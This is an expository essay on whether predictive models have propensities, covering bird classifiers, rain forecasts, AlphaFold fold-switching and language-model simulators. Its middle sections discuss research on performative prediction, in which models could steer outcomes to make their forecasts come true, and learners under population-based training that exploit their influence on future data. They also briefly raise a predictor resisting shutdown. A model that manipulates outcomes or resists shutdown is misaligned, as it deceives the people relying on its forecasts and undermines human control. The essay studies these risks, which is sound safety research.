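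The test with easy and hard questions also resembles the vault problem, but Mallen and colleagues had the correct answers to the hard questions and could check the probe against them. The vault's owners would have no such answers for a theft they couldn't detect. They could stage thefts, hide them from the camera, and see whether the reporter still answers that the diamond is there. That would expose a simple human simulator, but a reporter could pass and still be wrong about a method of theft that nobody had thought to stage.

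## Do predictive models have propensities at all?

The model in the vault example only predicts what a camera will show. A tester can measure its accuracy, but it is less obvious that the model tends to do anything. The same doubt applies to image classifiers, weather models and chess networks that imitate human players.

There are four main views. Some researchers hold that a predictor is only more or less accurate, so "tendency" is another word for error. Others think it has tendencies in the plain sense that a fragile glass tends to break. A third view is that the tendencies belong to the people or processes the model predicts. The fourth is that a predictor might acquire tendencies that matter once its predictions start to change what it predicts.

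### Nothing but accuracy

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors defend the accuracy-only view and propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing else favours either. A chess program that plays to win is goal-directed, because its makers could just as well have built it to lose. An ordinary classifier has no such preference, because its training rewards only a match between its probabilities and the data.

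One argument that predictive models have no propensities is that a perfect predictor cannot favour anything. Given the data and some starting assumptions, each question has one correct probability, and the predictor must output it. A real network only approximates that probability, but more computing power should reduce the error.

They make an exception for a classifier whose training gives one class double weight, which they say does have a preference. Suppose engineers double the penalty for errors on ill patients' X-rays. If a patient's true chance of disease is p, the output q that minimises the average penalty is

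q = 2p / (1 + p)

The classifier therefore outputs 57% for a patient with a 40% chance of disease. But the engineers could get the same result by leaving the penalty unchanged and putting each ill patient's X-ray in the training data twice. By the definition above, the first classifier has a preference, while the second only predicts its data. A tester who has only the finished network can't tell which method produced it.

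The argument also depends on training having a single best answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that ordinary training often doesn't, because many explanations can fit the data equally well and a network may settle on one of them. The proposed system would avoid this by averaging over the plausible explanations. Existing image classifiers show what can happen without this averaging.

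### Going by the background

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that sort pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In the standard training set, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Only 240 of the 4,795 pictures break this pattern, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone.

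The researchers trained networks on several versions of the pictures. They then measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background each network handled worst:

| Background in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal pictures | Worst-group accuracy, bird on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matched the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matched the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |

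The network in the last row did worse than guessing on its worst group, yet it recognised the birds well when the background was gone. Nobody had retrained it in between. It could tell the birds apart, but it tended to go by the background when there was one. (Some of its skill may have come from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.)

Reliance on backgrounds meets the three requirements that Voudouris and colleagues set for a disposition. It has a causal basis, comes in degrees and allows comparisons between systems. It is less clearly a propensity in their narrower sense, which requires the behaviour to vary with incentives. A forest behind a duck seems to make the task harder rather than give the network an incentive to answer "landbird". However, they allow that there may be other kinds of disposition besides capabilities and propensities.

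Difficulty matters less in tests that set texture against shape. Researchers make pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Kirichenko and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, went by shape only 21.4% of the time, whereas people usually go by shape. This is hard to call an error, because the network's training did not determine the right label for such a picture.

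### Replacing the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether networks had learned the features they did not seem to use. As Jiao and colleagues did with Maia-2, they retrained only the last layer, which weighs the features that earlier layers compute. They used a small set of examples in which the misleading cue was no longer useful.

The table includes two text classifiers, which output a label and don't converse:

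| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | The person's sex | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| How two sentences are related | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

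The large gains in the first two rows suggest that the networks had already learned most of what they needed. The averages weight each group by how common it is in the training data, and every network's average accuracy was higher before the change. Relying on the background was therefore a tendency that improved accuracy on the data the network had learned from, so "error" is a poor name for it.

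The same method can reveal an inability. In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise in its bottom half. The two halves always agreed during training, and the networks learned to use only the top. On test pictures where the halves disagreed, they scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half accurately when it was a handwritten 7 or 9, but did much less well when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. Both sets of networks failed the original test in the same way, but those trained on the digits had learned the neglected feature, while those trained on the vehicles apparently had not learned it well.

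The preference for texture falls between these cases. Training a new last layer on pictures without their normal textures raised ResNet-50's reliance on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Much of the preference therefore seems to come from the earlier layers, which may not compute shape in a form that a new last layer can easily use.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, argue that the remedy is incomplete. They reproduced the gain on birds, then tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign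 lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of the pictures activated individual units in the network. Some units responded only to patches, and the new layer did not use them. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The new layer kept some of these mixed units, and although it can change how much weight a unit gets, it can't separate the unit's two signals. After retraining, the network detected 98.6% of malignant lesions with an added patch, compared with 85.8% of those without, so patches may still have influenced its answers. Le and colleagues caution that their activity maps may be inaccurate and that the findings on skin lesions may not apply to other data.

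### A forecast of rain that never falls

Some tendencies come from the way training scores a prediction. Suppose that on certain days either 0 mm or 10 mm of rain falls, with equal probability, and nothing in the data reveals which. A model must forecast a single amount, and its training penalises the square of the error. The average penalty for a forecast f is

½f² + ½(10 − f)² = (f − 5)² + 25

The best forecast is 5 mm, with an average penalty of 25. A forecast of 0 or 10 mm would be exactly right half the time, but its average penalty would be 50. A well-trained model therefore forecasts 5 mm, an amount that never falls on these days.

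On the accuracy-only view, the model has done its task perfectly, but which forecasts count as perfect depends on the penalty. If training penalised the size of the error instead of its square, every forecast from 0 to 10 mm would have the same average penalty of 5. Accuracy would then not determine which of these the model forecast, so something else would have to explain its usual forecast.

The 5 mm forecast is not necessarily a tendency. The same model can forecast 0 mm on a day that is certain to be dry and 10 mm on a day that is certain to be wet, but it may be unable to distinguish "0 or 10" from "definitely 5". To find out, a tester could add days on which exactly 5 mm always falls, so that the model would forecast 5 mm on both kinds of day. The tester could then replace the model's last layer with one that gives a probability to each amount, and train that layer on equal numbers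 of the two kinds.

If the new layer quickly learns to give 0 and 10 mm a 50% chance each on the uncertain days, and 5 mm a 100% chance on the others, the network already distinguished the two kinds of day. The old forecast then reflected the penalty and the single-number output, not missing information. If the new layer gives the same probabilities every day (25% for 0 mm, 50% for 5 mm and 25% for 10 mm), the network probably can't distinguish them. That is quite possible, because training on squared error never required it to. A network with random weights and the same kind of last layer would again serve as a comparison.

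A protein that folds into two shapes raises a similar problem, although a structure predictor may output one shape rather than a mixture.

### Whose tendency is it?

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that people mistakenly attribute to a predictive network the tendencies of the things it predicts. The essay is mainly about GPT, the kind of language model behind many chatbots, but its argument also covers networks that predict pixels or the states of a game. Janus compares such a network to the laws of physics, which govern both a person with plans and a falling rock but have no plans themselves. Similarly, a network can predict a ruthless villain on one page and the villain's downfall on the next without sharing the villain's aims.

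According to the essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor can therefore still simulate weak agents. On this view, when Maia-2 blunders at a low rating, the tendency to blunder belongs to the beginners whose moves it predicts.

Janus also argues against treating the network as an agent that values accurate prediction. One would expect such an agent to make its future text easier to predict, and perhaps to resist being switched off. But during GPT's initial training, the network only predicts existing text. Nobody acts on its output and feeds the consequences back, so training does not reward the network for them.

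A tester can partly check whether a tendency belongs to the network or to the people it imitates by comparing the two. Suppose 70% of players castle kingside in each of a set of chess positions. If a network trained to imitate them gives that move a probability of 70%, its tendency matches theirs. If it gives 90%, the extra 20 percentage points come from the network or its training. A program that always plays the network's most likely move would castle kingside every time in both cases, but that would be due to how the program picks moves.

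This view works less well for the other examples. A bird has no tendency to be a landbird when it stands in a forest, and no weather system produces the 5 mm of rain. The tendencies in these predictions have to belong to the network, perhaps together with the procedure that trained it.

It is also uncertain whether a good predictor works as a simulator at all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) lists several things a capable language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world and an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy. Good predictions in training don't show which of these a network is, though each could behave very differently in new situations.

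### Predictions that change the outcome

Some predictions, unlike rain forecasts, can affect the outcomes they predict. Researchers call this performative prediction. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, investors sell because of the prediction, and the market falls.

Suppose a published forecast of 90 makes a share price end the year close to 90, while a forecast of 110 makes it end somewhere around 110. Both forecasts are right on average, so average accuracy doesn't favour either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that even a pure predictor might in effect choose between such forecasts, which is the kind of freedom its main argument was meant to exclude.

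One forecast may also be more accurate than the other. If the price typically ends within 1 of the lower forecast but within 10 of the higher one, the lower forecast has roughly a hundredth of the squared error. A model that minimised its error and accounted for its own influence would forecast the fall. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because predictable futures need not be good. Investors might not prevent the fall even if they all disliked it, since each would still be better off selling.

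Whether a model would behave like this depends on how it generalises. If it was trained on old data, that data contains no cases in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome, and none in which the prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the data gives the model no incentive either to consider its influence or to ignore it. This weakens janus's argument somewhat, because a network might not ignore its influence even if training gave it no reason to exploit it.

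One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. People could commit to ignoring some predictions at random, so that this situation would be normal. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that other AI systems might still anticipate the prediction and act on it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes separating prediction from the choice of which forecast to publish. The predictor would estimate what would happen if somebody published a given forecast. In the example, it would estimate that publishing 90 leads to about 90 and publishing 110 leads to about 110. A separate program would choose between the two forecasts using written criteria that people can inspect, so any tendency to publish the higher one would belong to that program.

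The predictor's training would have to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers would train it on a fixed dataset and never reward or select a version because of what its predictions caused. They could not even choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the risk that remains:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

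R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. This limit is reassuring only if both numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't measure in a real system. The result covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and it doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

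### Two tests for exploiting influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners exploit their influence on future data. They distinguish three senses of "having an incentive". An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so.

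In their prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction is normally zero for both, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions of zero give an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

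Ordinary training almost never led learners to exploit this. It corrects each prediction according to its immediate error, so it penalises the error the trick adds and gives no credit for the later benefit. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often predicted the second number less accurately to make the first one easier to predict. Training still measured success by prediction error, but the selection step could favour learners that had benefited from their own earlier predictions.

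In the other test, which used RL, a learner could gain half a point at each step by "defecting", but would then lose a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the immediate reward, so they should always have defected. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate instead.

Q-learning, a simpler method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in 10 of 30 runs, with no selection between learners. Because the learner usually repeated its last action, most of its data came from cooperating after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defecting after defection, which gives −½. This made cooperation look better than it was, without any planning by the learner. However, the failures depended on an unusual starting point, and without it the learners always came to defect.

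Moving learners between copies of the environment largely solved the problem in both tests, because a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier sacrifices. It didn't help in a simulated news service, where recommending an article made users more interested in similar ones. There, population-based training made the system better at predicting users' clicks but also changed users' interests more. The researchers had built this influence into the simulation, so the result shows only that the choice of training method can increase it.

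### What has to count as an incentive

If an incentive must be something that a system wants when it acts, a frozen predictor probably has no incentives and therefore no propensities. Counting any input that changes the output as an incentive would give every predictor incentives, but it would also put a blurred X-ray in the same category as a reward.

Krueger and colleagues' terms suggest a more useful meaning of "propensity", which is a tendency that responds to an incentive in training. Training contains an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour improves a score that affects which network training produces. A tester can check for such a response by changing the score or the data, retraining, and seeing whether the tendency changes. The tester still has to rule out separately that the task was too difficult for the network, for example by showing that the original network can do it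 when the misleading cue is absent.

By this standard, the bird classifiers have a propensity to rely on the background. The background helped them in training, they used it much less when it no longer did, and they could recognise the birds without it. The 5 mm forecast reflects a propensity if the network can distinguish the uncertain days from the others, and partly an inability if it can't. Maia-2's beginner moves also reflect a propensity, because its training rewarded matching beginners and it can find better moves, as it does at higher skill settings.

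For a share-price model to have a propensity to influence the world, the prices that follow its forecasts must also affect which version of the model is kept. This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if a bank retrains its model every month and keeps whichever version has been most accurate in use, which is a slow form of population-based training.

The bank could check for influence by publishing a random half of the forecasts and sealing the rest. If the published forecasts are more accurate than the sealed ones, publication is probably helping to make them come true. To find out whether the model has learned to exploit this, the bank would also need a second model, trained the same way but selected only on the sealed forecasts. If the first model makes forecasts that come true only when published more often than the second does, selection has probably given it a propensity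 that the second lacks.

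## Did AlphaFold know a protein's second shape or remember it?

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Some proteins have two shapes, and for these it usually returns only one. Researchers can sometimes get the other shape by changing the input. One group argues that the network infers this second shape from evidence in the input, and another argues that it memorized the shape from its training data.

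If the network infers second shapes rather than recalling them, researchers could use it to discover ones that nobody has observed. Otherwise, it will mostly return shapes they already know.

### Proteins with two folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Parts of the chain coil into helices, others lie side by side in flat sheets, and the arrangement of these parts is the protein's fold. A fold-switching protein changes from one arrangement to another, for example when it binds to another molecule. Estimates of the share of proteins that do this range from 0.5% to about 5%.

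One end of RfaH, a protein that helps bacteria control their genes, forms helices when the protein is inactive and a sheet when it is active. KaiB, part of a bacterial body clock, also has two shapes, one for day and one for night.

AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence and an alignment, which is a table of related sequences, mostly from other species, with one sequence per row and matching positions in the same column. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. For instance, a positive charge at one position may need a negative charge at the other. Columns that change together therefore suggest which parts of the chain are close together. AlphaFold 2 uses the alignment to estimate the distances between amino acids and builds a three-dimensional structure from those distances.

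### The case for inference

*Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues, 2023) starts with a puzzle about KaiB. Given the full alignment for KaiB from one species, AlphaFold 2 predicted the night form, although the day form is more stable. It predicted the day form when the alignment included only the 50 closest relatives, but predicted the night form again when it included the closest 100.

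AF-Cluster is based on the suspicion that different relatives of a protein carry evidence for different folds, and that evidence from the larger group obscures evidence from the smaller. The method groups the relatives' sequences by similarity and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group separately. It predicted both folds of KaiB, RfaH and a human protein called MAD2. It failed on three other proteins, whose second fold appears when several copies join.

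Wayment-Steele and colleagues also gave the clusters to MSA Transformer, a network trained only on sequences, so it can't have been recalling structures. Its output contained evidence for both forms of KaiB. The clusters therefore contain information about both forms, but this doesn't show that AlphaFold 2 uses it.

To test whether it does, the researchers shuffled the columns. This keeps the same amino acids in each column but breaks the links between columns, as in this invented example with electric charges:

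| Sequence | Position 12 | Position 60 | Position 60, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | + |
| B | + | − | − |
| C | − | + | − |
| D | − | + | + |

The charges are opposite in all four sequences before shuffling and in only two afterwards. The supplement to *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* describes this test on a KaiB variant. AlphaFold 2 had predicted the variant's night form from ten close relatives. Only one of ten shuffled alignments still gave the night form, and all ten predictions had lower confidence. With no relatives, AlphaFold 2 wrongly predicted the day form.

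The shuffling is good evidence that the links between columns affected this prediction. But AlphaFold 2 might have used those links either to work out the shape or as a cue for a shape it had learned in training. Breaking the links would spoil the prediction in both cases.

Laboratory tests don't settle the question either. Wayment-Steele and colleagues confirmed that the KaiB variant takes the night form. They also used AlphaFold 2 to choose three mutations that should switch another KaiB protein from the day form to the night form, and the mutations raised the share of molecules in the night form from 11% to 86%. These predictions were useful and correct, but researchers had published both KaiB folds years earlier, so the network may have matched new sequences to folds in its training data. It also predicted the effect of the three mutations without an alignment, so it could not have inferred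 the fold from linked columns.

### The case for memory

Lauren Porter's group at the US National Library of Medicine replied that AlphaFold 2 often doesn't need the alignment. In *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* (2023), predictions from single sequences closely matched AF-Cluster's for KaiB and for the switching end of RfaH. But Wayment-Steele and colleagues got conflicting results for KaiB. When they removed the alignment, about half of the variants predicted in the night form changed to another structure.

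In a much larger test, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 280,000 predictions for 92 fold-switching proteins whose two folds were both probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. The predictions came from several versions of AlphaFold, including AlphaFold 3, and several ways of altering the alignment. A protein counted as a success if each of its folds resembled at least one prediction. Even with about 3,000 attempts per protein, all the methods together succeeded on only 32 of the 92, or 35%. AF-Cluster alone succeeded on 18.

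An earlier analysis had found evidence for both folds in the alignments of 56 of these proteins. AlphaFold 2 still missed a fold in 35 of the 56, so it often fails to use that evidence.

Chakravarty and colleagues then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins outside the training data, and succeeded on one. Seven proteins are too few to show that the success rate was lower than 35% for this group. If the true rate were 35% in both groups, one success or none in seven would happen about 23% of the time. Five of the seven were also distant relatives of RfaH, so they weren't independent tests, and another isn't known to switch folds.

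One of the six failures also depended on the input. Sa1 is an engineered protein that switches between a bundle of three helices and a mixed fold. None of the 2,555 predictions in the benchmark gave the bundle. Porter's group later entered Sa1 with just one related sequence that forms the bundle, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the bundle. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* (2025) describes the technique. Two sequences are far too few to show which columns change together, so the related sequence probably acted as a cue for a learned fold. The result supports the memory explanation, but it also shows that thousands of failed attempts didn't establish that AlphaFold 2 was unable to predict the bundle.

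AlphaFold 2 outputs a confidence score with each prediction, the closest thing it has to a self-report. Chakravarty and colleagues used these scores to pick each protein's more stable fold, but they were right half the time, no better than guessing.

### Does the choice of relatives matter?

Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) argued in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* that random samples of an alignment work better than clusters. That would count against the idea that clustering helps by separating the evidence for each fold. Wayment-Steele and colleagues had found the opposite for KaiB, where only one of 500 random samples of ten sequences gave the day form.

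Sample size may explain much of the disagreement. *SF-Cluster* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of choosing sequences on 48 cases, including fold-switching proteins. The new method found the less common shape more often than AF-Cluster, but so did random samples of the same size. Success rose with the number of distinct sequences up to about 30, and AF-Cluster's samples were often smaller.

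They also gave the chosen alignments to Boltz-1, a predictor with a different design. Of ten proteins, it found the target shape for none when given single sequences, four when given the chosen alignments, and three when given random alignments of the same size. The alignments helped, even if the exact choice of relatives mattered little. But Boltz-1 may also have trained on the target shapes, so this test doesn't show whether it inferred them or recalled them either.

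### Training without the second folds

A more direct test is to train a network on data that leaves out proteins' alternative shapes. Bryant and Noé did this with CFold, a network that uses AlphaFold 2's design. In their tests, it correctly predicted 57% of the missing shapes, mostly ones that differed only slightly or moderately from the shapes in its training data. A network with this design can therefore predict some shapes it hasn't trained on.

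Fold switching is a much bigger change. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested CFold on eight fold-switching proteins. Its training data contained the usual fold of all eight but the second fold of only one. Given full alignments, CFold predicted all nine folds in its training data and none of the seven missing ones. After 1,300 to 4,300 attempts per protein, with several ways of choosing the sequences, it had found one of the seven with high confidence, a form of KaiB that met only the looser of two similarity standards. AlphaFold 2 can predict both folds of all but one of the eight proteins.

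In a 2025 reply to their critics, Wayment-Steele and colleagues identified 12 clusters, out of 345 for RfaH and MAD2, from which AlphaFold 2 gave a correct fold at least half the time. Shuffling the alignment columns made it succeed less often. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) then ran CFold 100 times on each of these 12 clusters, whose alignments were central to the dispute.

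| Input | AlphaFold 2 | CFold |
|---|---|---|
| RfaH, full alignment | Helices | Sheet |
| The switching end of RfaH, single sequence | Helices | Helices |
| The 12 disputed clusters | A correct fold at least half the time | No correct fold in 1,200 attempts |

The first row is strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 remembered the helical form. Both networks received the same alignment, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted that form, and it was probably the only one of the two that had trained on it.

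The second row weakens one of the group's earlier arguments. Chakravarty and colleagues had found that AlphaFold 2 predicted helices in all 25 attempts when given only the sequence of RfaH's switching end, although that piece forms a sheet when isolated in the laboratory. They took this as a sign that the network had memorised the helical form. But CFold, which was not trained on that form, also predicts helices from this sequence, so a network can make this prediction without having memorised the form.

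The third row is hard to interpret. Four of the clusters should have produced RfaH's sheet form, which was in CFold's training data and which CFold predicts from the full alignment. CFold didn't produce that form from any of them, so the absence of second folds from its training data can't explain all its failures. Lee and Porter think the clusters contain too little evidence for an accurate prediction and that AlphaFold 2 relies on memorized structures instead. But CFold might simply be worse at using small alignments, which would lead to the same failures.

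CFold also trained on fewer structures than AlphaFold 2, and Schafer and Porter accept that a more varied training set might have taught AlphaFold 2 broader principles. They doubt this because earlier research found that the design works almost as well with 10,000 structures as with more than 100,000, and CFold had over 50,000. That finding may not hold for something as rare as fold switching. The best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 without the disputed folds, but they say this would take a great deal of computing power.

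AlphaFold 2 probably relies on training data for many of its predictions of large fold switches. CFold's one success with KaiB and its better results on smaller changes suggest that inference contributes too.

### Using the same control on other systems

Changing an alignment doesn't change the network's weights, so unlike fine-tuning, it can't teach the network a new fold. If the second fold appears, the network could already produce it. The tester still doesn't know whether that ability is general or covers only familiar cases, but a retrained network can help to find out.

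Suppose a chess network finds a famous queen sacrifice, but only when its input includes the earlier moves of the game. Those moves might help it analyse the position or recognise the game. The tester could train a second network the same way, on the same data without that game or any copies of it. If the second network also finds the sacrifice, memory of the game isn't necessary. If it doesn't, it may just be a weaker player, so the tester should check that it can still find equally difficult sacrifices in games that both networks trained on.

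### A preference for familiar proteins

AlphaFold's reliance on its training data can also cause errors on proteins with only one known shape. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024), in *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, describe two versions of a human protein, BCCIPα and BCCIPβ, whose sequences are about 80% identical but whose folds are completely different. AlphaFold 2 and 3 predict the β version correctly but give the α version the same shape. Only the β version's shape was available when the models were trained.

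The failures on Sa1 and BCCIPα are different in kind, whether or not a predictor can have propensities in the full sense. AlphaFold 2 can produce Sa1's bundle but usually returns the other fold. None of the methods Porter's group tried has produced BCCIPα's real shape, so that failure is more likely to be an inability.

Models trained only on protein sequences have a similar bias. They tend to give higher probabilities to the kinds of sequence that were common in their training data. A low probability for a mutated protein could therefore mean that the mutation is harmful, or only that the training data contained few proteins like it. Work in 2026 found that correcting for this bias improves the models' predictions.
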